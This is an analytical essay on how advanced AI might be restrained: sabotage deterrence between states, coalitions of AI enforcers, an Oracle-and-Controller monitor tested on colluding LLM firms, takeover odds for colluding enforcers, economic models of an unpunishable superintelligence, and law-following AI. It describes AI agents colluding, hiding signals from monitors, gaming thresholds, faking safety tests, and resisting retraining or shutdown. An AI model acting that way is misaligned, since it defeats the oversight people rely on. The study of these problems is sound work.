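### Sabotage between states

A national government can limit the companies on its territory, but nobody has that authority over the United States or China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

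Their reasoning resembles Fearon's. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that foresees this should decide not to race. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes the link to Fearon explicit. Other countries might happily let a rival build superintelligence if it could guarantee not to use the advantage against them, but a state with a decisive lead could break any treaty it had signed.

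Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting training or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. physical attacks on those sites;
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

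They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. But a state couldn't easily protect itself against them, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

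The measures a state would be most willing to use may also be the least effective deterrents. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so secret sabotage of a rival's training run is hard to detect. The rival may blame a software fault and start again, in which case the sabotage has delayed one project without deterring the next. A missile strike would be an unmistakable warning, but a government might reasonably hesitate to fire one at a country with nuclear weapons.

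States also have to recognise a dangerous project in time. Satellite images show data centres but not the programs running inside them. Suppose three rivals are watching, and each has a 60 percent chance of spotting and stopping a dangerous project. If they act independently, only about 6 percent of such projects succeed. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless data centre for a dangerous one, they will attack about 14 percent of harmless centres.

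Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce such mistakes with inspections, possibly by AI systems that examine a site and report only whether it complies with agreed limits. They also want states to tell each other in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and to build large data centres far from cities. They dismiss a purely voluntary moratorium because they think states would break the treaty if nobody threatened force. Hobbes similarly thought that people would not keep covenants without a power to enforce them.

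They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and see it as a way to give states time to develop better verification methods. More openness might not keep the peace in the meantime. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns that a government that learns more about a rival's progress may become more worried and more inclined to attack.

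## Using AI systems as the enforcers

Court orders, chip licences and threats of sabotage all depend on governments still being stronger than the AI they want to limit. If people fall behind the strongest AI systems, other AI systems might be able to enforce limits on people's behalf.

### A coalition of AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects companies and armies to give AI agents more and more freedom, because those that hold back will lose to their competitors. He thinks this competition will favour selfish agents. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to do better. Even if some developers build well-behaved systems, others won't, so people need protection that doesn't depend on every AI being good.

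Hendrycks's proposal, the "AI Leviathan", is named after Hobbes's Leviathan and modelled on Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy. Many AI agents, with help from people, would pool their power to stop any agent that tried to exploit the others or seize control. In return, they would get protection and order. Hendrycks thinks incentives and regulation may keep a malicious AI from appearing, but considers a Leviathan the best defence against one that already exists. Its members would need ways to cooperate openly despite having different goals. He wants developers to build these early, because the internet's designers gave little thought to security and decades of patches haven't fully made up for it.

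He concedes several risks. The coalition would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined, and power often concentrates at the top. Weapons let weak humans defeat strong ones, but there may be no equally effective weapon against an AI with few vulnerabilities. The members might also collude against people, which he says would be catastrophic. Finally, a Leviathan replaces the risk from one agent with risks to the whole system, because a fault shared by the coalition's members could leave everybody who relied on it unprotected at once.

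To discourage collusion, Hendrycks wants the AI systems to need people. But he admits that people have little to offer advanced AI, so developers would have to create the dependence, for example by designing systems that work properly only if people are doing well. Any system that escaped this requirement would have an advantage over the rest. He thinks the arrangement might help in the short term.

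### Rules outside the agents

A coalition also needs rules and a way of applying them. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, work this out in more detail. They assume that training can't guarantee that an agent has the goals its developers intended, so they put all the enforcement outside the agent:

1. A public document, the manifest, lists what agents may not do and what will happen if they do it.
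2. A monitor, the Oracle, checks the agents' recorded actions and messages against the manifest.
3. When the Oracle finds a violation, a second component, the Controller, changes the agent's status, for example from active to warned, fined or suspended. Each status has its own restrictions, and an agent that behaves well can become active again.
4. A permanent log, which allows additions but no changes, records every decision so that auditors can check it.

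The manifest gives each rule an "or else", meaning a penalty for breaking it. Pierucci and colleagues think that instructions without a penalty work only as long as the agent is disposed to follow them, which is close to what Hobbes said about covenants without the sword.

They also claim that their approach works better for large numbers of agents. Agents that behave well alone may still do harm together, and a thousand agents form nearly 500,000 pairs. Instead of testing every pair, designers would check once that the rules leave agents nothing to gain from bad behaviour, and then only keep track of each agent's status. This seems too optimistic if new agents are more capable than those the designers had in mind. Such agents may find loopholes that earlier ones missed and have more to gain from using them.

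### An experiment with two firms

The same group tested the framework in a simulated market in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two AI agents ran competing firms that could each make the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but both could see past prices, quantities and profits. They could collude by specialising in different products, which gave each firm a near-monopoly. Lin and colleagues had reported in 2024 that AI agents would do this without being told to collude.

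The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, they faced the Oracle and Controller and risked warnings, fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profits, and suspension from the market. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against copies of themselves and against one another, for six pairings and 90 runs in each condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised and dominated their products than independent competitors would.

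| | No rules | Written ban | Oracle and Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban did very little to reduce collusion, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. But the Controller issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, which suggests that the agents changed their behaviour largely because they were penalised, and less because they had read about the penalties.

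This is good evidence that penalties can restrain AI agents that ignore instructions. Some of the improvement may be superficial, since the Controller's notices told firms to diversify, which lowers the collusion score directly. But the written ban also told firms not to specialise, and they mostly kept specialising. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game the fixed thresholds.

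The experiment doesn't test an AI Leviathan, because the Oracle was ordinary code that compared the firms' output with preset limits. The agents were far more sophisticated than this code, but they could only choose quantities, so they had no way to attack it or refuse to pay. A simple enforcer can therefore discipline cleverer agents if it controls what they earn and they can't interfere with it. The difficult part is preventing a superintelligence from interfering. An agent that took over the computers running the Controller could collude freely and never pay a fine.

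### Artificial agents that accepted a sovereign

Two earlier studies had artificial agents set up an authority of their own. One of them, the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), put four identical programs on a four-by-four grid, where they learned by trial and error which moves earned the most points. Each program could farm its own squares or invade a neighbour's. An invader gained 10 points and its victim lost 25. Ordinary learning programs kept invading one another, and their scores improved only slowly and unreliably.

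Long then made three changes. Each program learned from the others' experience as well as its own. The programs could vote to defer to a sovereign, and a majority vote bound every program. When a vote passed, they all received a bonus. Over 250,000 moves, invasions fell to zero.

However, this sovereign was built into the rules of the game. Once a vote had passed, the programs could only stay on their own land and farm it until the next vote, so nobody could cheat the sovereign or fight it. The study tested whether self-interested programs would learn to choose an authority that always succeeded, and they did. Long suggested that later researchers make the sovereign a separate agent and find out how bad it could be at punishing before cooperation collapsed. That would come much closer to testing Hobbes's condition about a power "not great enough".

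*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Every agent needed food each day and could farm, trade, rob or donate, though none ever donated. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede, and if it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate, supposedly in return for protection.

In all four of the initial runs, everyone ended up under a single agent. The study compared behaviour before and after this happened across 85 runs:

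| Share of all actions | Before a sovereign | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to settle under one ruler, compared with 21 days in one ordinary run. They kept starting fights because they had forgotten losing earlier ones.

The fall in robbery is large, but the design encouraged it. The agents' instructions described a desire for peace and stability, and the rules stopped subordinates from resisting their superior or leaving him. GPT-3.5 had also almost certainly learned about Hobbes from its training text. Dai and colleagues sensibly describe the result as a Hobbesian pattern under scarcity rather than as evidence about real societies.

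Neither study can show what happens when one agent is much stronger than the others. Long's programs were identical, and Dai and colleagues deliberately kept their agents close in strength so that none would quickly dominate. Under their formula, an agent two standard deviations stronger than its opponent would win only about 60 percent of the time. The formula also counted only the two fighters' own strength, so an agent's subordinates could not help it win. A far stronger agent would have won nearly every fight and become the sovereign, with permission to rob everyone else. A proper test would need a sovereign that can lose and agents that can combine their strength in a fight.

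Later research has begun to test AI agents in formal government roles. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru placed agents under different structures of authority and scored how far they broke rules and abused their positions. They conclude that developers should have to establish an AI official's integrity before deploying it.

### When the enforcers combine

If only AI systems about as capable as a superintelligence can stop it, people can't stop the enforcers either. Suppose there are five such systems, each of strength 4, while everyone else together has strength 1. Some of the five try to take over, and the remaining systems fight on the side of the people. The contest formula, with *m* = 2, gives these chances of a successful takeover:

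| Systems that join the takeover | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 99.8% |

People are fairly safe from any one of these systems but almost helpless if all five act together, so they need enforcers that they can trust or that can't join together.

Hendrycks thinks it plausible that a group of AI systems with differing goals would be less dangerous than one powerful system. A good argument for this is that systems conspiring against people would have to agree on how to divide what they took, and afterwards no authority could hold them to the agreement. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. A system that expected its partners to become stronger than it would have reason to keep people in power, since its partners might turn on it next.

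Recruiting partners would also be risky. If a system needed two others, and each had a 30 percent chance of reporting the plot, the plot would stay secret only about half the time. People could make reporting more likely by rewarding informers, as competition authorities do when they reduce the penalty for the first firm to confess to a cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes such leniency programmes among the human methods to adapt for AI, along with sanctions and audits.

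Separately developed systems might also go wrong in different ways. If each of the five independently has a 10 percent chance of joining a takeover, the chance that at least three join is about 0.9 percent. With ten systems, a takeover would need six to have a better than even chance of winning, and the chance that six or more join is about 0.015 percent.

These figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that the systems fail independently. Suppose each system still has a 10 percent chance of joining, but half of that comes from a flaw they all share. The chance of a majority then rises to about 5 percent, whether there are five systems or ten. Adding enforcers protects people from separate failures but not from shared ones. Shared flaws are quite likely, since developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

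The market experiment also counts against relying on differences between systems. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no evidence that pairing models from different companies reliably disrupted collusion. Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged a collusion score of about 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs of identical models. The mixed pairs colluded without exchanging messages. But dividing two products is much easier than planning a takeover, and firms without rules faced no punishment, so this is only weak evidence about enforcers that would lose everything if a plot failed.

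Differing goals may even make a deal easier. In the same 2023 paper, Hendrycks describes an AI that makes moral decisions by simulating a parliament of ethical theories, whose delegates can compromise because they care about different things. AI enforcers might compromise for the same reason. Two systems that want the same computers are rivals, but if one wants computers and the other wants land, both could get what they want. Both might also want to end people's ability to shut them down.

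A plot could also be hard to notice. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions that look innocent to a monitor. Even when the harm is obvious, investigators may struggle to work out which agents caused it, which Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem.

Enforcers could also fail without plotting anything. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists free-riding, costly enforcement and "punishment cascades" among the problems to expect in groups of AI agents. An AI enforcer might leave a dangerous job to the others, like the members of the coalition of nine who stayed home. Or it might mistakenly punish another enforcer, which might treat this as an attack and retaliate.

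The case for using AI enforcers with differing goals is strongest when a few systems go wrong for unrelated reasons and the rest stand to gain from exposing them. It is weakest when all the enforcers share a flaw or would all be better off without human control. Nobody knows how often capable systems would fail together in this way, and we can't find out from experiments on markets.

### Limiting what the enforcers can do

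People could try to prevent a takeover by giving AI enforcers less power. One system might look for violations and report them, while people decided on the penalties and controlled the off switches. A monitor that can only send reports can't easily seize power, though it could still lie or keep quiet about another system's offence. People could plant fake violations to test whether it reports them.

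This arrangement lets people use an AI system's greater ability to notice and understand without handing over the means of force. It would help most with detection and judgment, while people still control the computers and have time to act. It would help much less against an agent that could win before anyone had read the report. The enforcers would then need permission to act on their own, very quickly and with enough force to beat a superintelligence, and with those powers they could also threaten people.

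In that case people would have to rely on the enforcers' goals. The AI Leviathan was meant to protect people from AI systems with bad goals, but it would then need an agent-level remedy for its own members. That would still be much easier than making every AI system in the world trustworthy. In the example with five systems, people need three that will stay loyal, and the other two can be as selfish as Hendrycks expects.

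They would also have to know which three to trust. Another AI could examine the candidates, but then someone would have to examine that AI, as in Hobbes's regress. Watching the candidates' behavior would help only partly, because a disloyal system would have good reason to enforce the rules faithfully until enough others were ready to join it.

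## What might restrain an agent that nobody can punish

Suppose an AI becomes so strong that neither governments nor other AI systems can punish it. It might still leave people something, either because it gains by doing so or because its developers built it to respect certain limits.

### The bandit who stays

The idea that a robber can profit from restraint goes back to *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993). Olson, an American economist, got it from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who suppressed the roving bandits in his territory. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to the bandits, even though he took residents' money year after year, while bandits robbed them and soon moved on.

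A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. His victims have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only a share, since people who keep the rest will go on working. He even has a reason to spend money on them. If he collects a third of the country's income, a dollar spent on a road pays for itself if the road adds at least three dollars to that income. Olson compares this "stationary bandit" to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water.

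The stationary bandit sets taxes at whatever level brings in the most, and he stays moderate only while he expects to remain in power. Suppose a farm is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by taxing it, but one who expects to fall within five gains more by seizing it. He can promise not to seize it, but no court can hold him to the promise. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers in history who consistently respected their subjects' property.

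Some rulers don't follow their own financial interest. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether stationary bandits maximise profit, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both ruled for decades and caused famines that killed millions of the people whose work supported the state.

### Three cases without punishment

Thompson applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that wants people's zinc and is too strong for them to punish.

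In his most hopeful case, several equally strong AI systems each control their own area. People can't resist the local AI, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. If the local AI takes everything, they leave for good and its income falls. So it may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay.

People have this protection only if some rival would take less, the AI systems don't collude, and people are able to leave. East Germany closed its border in Berlin in 1961 after millions had left for the West, and an AI stronger than any government could presumably stop people from leaving too. Olson also thought that evenly matched leaders who each hold separate territory may become small-scale autocrats. He considered power-sharing more likely where rival groups live mixed together and none can defeat the rest.

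In the second case, one AI dominates, and people can't leave or make any other move. But if the AI takes everything this year, people will have less reason, and perhaps less equipment, to make zinc next year. The AI can instead tax them, taking part of their output every year and giving nothing in return.

Let *S* be its gain from taking everything once, *T* its yearly gain from taking part, and *s* its yearly gain after plunder. Its patience, *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year's gain counts compared with this year's. Taxing forever is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). Plunder is worth *S* now and *s* in every later year, or *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good when

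*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 2, taxing is worth at least as much to the AI as plunder only if its patience is at least 0.75. At a patience of 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and plunder 28, but at 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and plunder 12. The same condition applies to skimming, where *s* is what the AI gets after people have moved away.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies ahead. He thinks it might even limit itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more. But people would have to believe it would keep to that rate, and an AI that nobody can punish has the same trouble making credible promises as an autocrat.

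In the last case, the AI has no long-term stake and gets one chance to take what it finds. People respond by making only enough zinc for their own needs, which leaves too little to be worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Suppose buying zinc is worth 5 to it, and ignoring people and working on something else is worth 4. It will pay if it values zinc delivered later at least 80 percent as much as zinc delivered now. Otherwise it will leave people alone and work on something else.

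This restraint doesn't require people to organise, since each producer has a reason not to make things that an AI will steal. Thompson calls this the bleakest of his cases, but by his own payoffs, people who get paid in advance do better than people who pay tax. That is because he assumes this AI can seize zinc but can't force anyone to mine it, though an AI that powerful could probably do both.

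### What the AI still needs from people

According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can't punish or escape. But a patient AI may also plunder if it has little use for what people produce. The table shows how much this matters, using different numbers for the second case.

| Situation | *S* | *T* | *s* | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
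| People's land and energy are worth far more to the AI than their output | 100 | 4 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Machines replace most of the output lost through plunder | 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| Machines replace all of it | 10 | 4 | 4 | No amount is enough |
| People can destroy much of what the AI would seize | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The last row is based on a suggestion in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) that people might build a system to destroy resources an AI wants if the AI ever took over. That would make plunder less attractive, but the system could also go off by mistake.

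An AI's circumstances can make it impatient too. If it could invest what it seized at a 50 percent annual return, a unit of zinc next year would be worth only two-thirds of a unit today, even to an AI that didn't care when it reached its goal. In the original example, any return above a third would make plunder the better choice. An AI that saw a 30 percent chance each year of a rival destroying it would also be too impatient to refrain from plunder, because its patience couldn't exceed 0.7.

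The usual reason to expect continuing trade is comparative advantage. Thompson argues that an AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave the work to them, because it could spend its time on harder problems. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the point with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who can do Alice's tax return in an hour for $300. Even if Alice could do it in half an hour, she would give up $500 in fees, so she hires Betty.

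But unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself. If another copy costs $6 an hour to run and finishes the return in a minute, nobody needs to pay Betty more than 10 cents to do it. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work no longer paid for their feed. Comparative advantage gives people something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee a price they can live on. It also doesn't give an AI a reason to leave people land that the AI could use more profitably.

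"Restraint" can also mean very little, since Thompson says his reasoning covers enslavement. A patient AI would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if that increased what it got from them over time. He describes its self-interest as a shield against "gratuitous cruelty", but it wouldn't protect anyone from cruelty that was profitable, or help people who consume more than they will ever produce, such as many of the very old. And an AI that can tax or enslave everyone already has the power that enforcers were supposed to keep from it, so self-interest may limit only how it uses that power.

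Thompson also considers an AI that produces everything it needs and harms people only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein would try to make trade worthwhile earlier, while AI systems are roughly as capable as people. They expect a company to switch off or retrain any system that doesn't fully share the company's goals, since a system that shares 40 percent of them is worth much less than one that shares 80 percent. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. Police, courts and perhaps the army would side with the company, so the AI also has a reason to disable them.

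They represent the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, with illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threats of punishment hardly change the AI's choice, because it already expects deletion. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either, since the AI can't rely on people to respect that right as its abilities grow.

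Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to fight, because if either broke it there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and then for another. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, both will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, which is more than either would gain from a successful surprise attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could begin to deter it.

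Some evidence links trade with peace. Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern human groups that could keep trading indefinitely, so we can't learn much from them about an AI that may outgrow its trading partners.

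The figure of 1,667 ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say impatience would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if the deals come quickly. If an AI makes 100 deals a year and values each year's gains at 90 percent of the previous year's, trading forever is worth about 3,000 to it, less than the 5,000 from attacking.

Distrust can also ruin a profitable peace. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by trading (0). If lasting trade is worth 6,000, each side will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17 percent is enough. Trade therefore reduces Hobbes's problem of distrust but doesn't remove it.

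The most serious objection to legal rights for AI is that an AI could spend its earnings on becoming stronger until it no longer needed people. Rights would then speed up the kind of shift in strength that, in Fearon's account, leads to war. Salib and Goldstein reply that the incentive to cooperate is robust enough for rights to do more good than harm where they have any effect. But they accept that their proposal fails if human work and resources lose their value to AI, and they exclude from their argument systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Legal rights are therefore a more promising way to keep the peace with an AI that might win a fight than with one that certainly would.

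### Building in obedience to the law

All these restraints depend on what the AI stands to gain, which can change. An agent-level remedy would give it a reason to hold back even when it could gain from not holding back.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a restraint for AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would work loyally for its owner but refuse to break the law for them. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its owner. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop his car.

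Many earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few specific laws into code. Current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language, so an agent could look up the relevant ones, reason about them and ask a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the agent obeying the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and of tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs. They don't expect it to obey every minor rule or avoid all legal risk. In doubtful cases, the agent might predict what a court would decide, provided the prediction didn't depend on the agent bribing the judge.

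AI agents currently have no legal duties. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) argues, as he had earlier with Ramakrishnan, that telling AI systems to obey the law is a bit like telling cows to obey it, because the law imposes duties only on persons. They propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons.

A government could instead punish the owner after an AI breaks the law. But it may not detect the offence or be able to prove what caused the harm, and the owner may have too little money to pay. The owner may also be the government. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. Going without it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If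 an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a person under the relevant law, the state may be immune, and the staff believed the note was real.

The law already requires more of companies than paying for the damage they do. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors breach their duty to the company if they deliberately make it break the law, and they must also watch for lawbreaking by its staff. Governments have similar safeguards, including divided powers, soldiers' duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and rules that generally keep convicted felons out of the FBI.

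These precedents are a good reason to require that AI also be designed to obey the law, and to test for this before a government puts an AI in charge of a prison. They are weaker evidence that the requirement would work. Companies and governments act through people, many of whom have a conscience and all of whom can go to jail, whereas an AI agent would need a conscience of its own.

The obvious objection is that if developers could reliably build an AI that obeyed the law, they could presumably build one that didn't seize power, and nobody would need to police it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this. They regard law-following as a form of alignment and say that agents won't follow the law by default because current training methods often fail.

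They reply that if developers are going to train AI systems to respect any limits beyond their owners' wishes, the law is a better choice than the developers' own values. In a democracy, elected representatives make the law, it is mostly written down, and courts settle disputes about what it means. Regulators could also refuse to let an agent into a sensitive job until it had shown that it follows the law. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the idea, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

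That is a persuasive case for choosing the law as the goal of training, but it doesn't show that the training will work. Testing helps only if systems can't fake their results. If one candidate in ten is a henchman, and a test catches 80 percent of henchmen while passing every law-following system, about 2 percent of the approved systems will be henchmen. If henchmen can recognise the test and only 10 percent of them fail it, the figure rises to about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent expected with no test.

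Even an AI that always obeyed the law could gain power through loopholes, like the money-making AI in Schneier's scenario. *Law-Following AI* lists how to find and close these loopholes quickly among the questions that still need research.

### Whether the remedies compete

The two legal proposals differ on whether AI systems need rights. Salib and Goldstein think they need rights before legal duties can have much effect, because threats don't deter an agent with nothing to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties without granting any rights, since they rely on design more than on threats. Owning property would do little to improve the behaviour of an AI that already followed the law reliably, and might give it interests of its own to protect. But if an AI's training had failed, property might be one of its few reasons to cooperate. Developers can't yet reliably tell which kind of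 AI they have built, so there is a case for preparing for both.

In most other respects the remedies help each other, much as conscience and policing do in preventing ordinary crime. If most AI agents followed the law willingly, the authorities could concentrate on the few that didn't. Enforcement would also protect developers who trained their agents to be lawful from losing business to competitors whose agents would break the law for their customers.

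The remedies can work together even when an agent is certain to succeed. In the earlier example of an employee tempted to rob her company, the loot was worth 10 to her, her present life was worth 3, and her scruples counted for 1. If she were sure of getting away with it, she would steal, because 10 − 1 is more than 3. Raising her scruples to 5 wouldn't stop her, since 10 − 5 is still more than 3. Improving her life until it was worth 6 wouldn't stop her either, since 10 − 1 is more than 6. Both changes together would, because 10 − 5 is less than 6. Similarly, an AI that gained a fair amount from trading with people and had some aversion to breaking the law might not seek power, even if neither reason would be enough by itself.

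People have to arrange both before they lose the ability to punish the AI. Until then they can test it, retrain it, and refuse to deploy it if they don't like what they find. An AI strong enough to escape any punishment could probably refuse retraining as well, so people would have to live with whatever goals it had by then.
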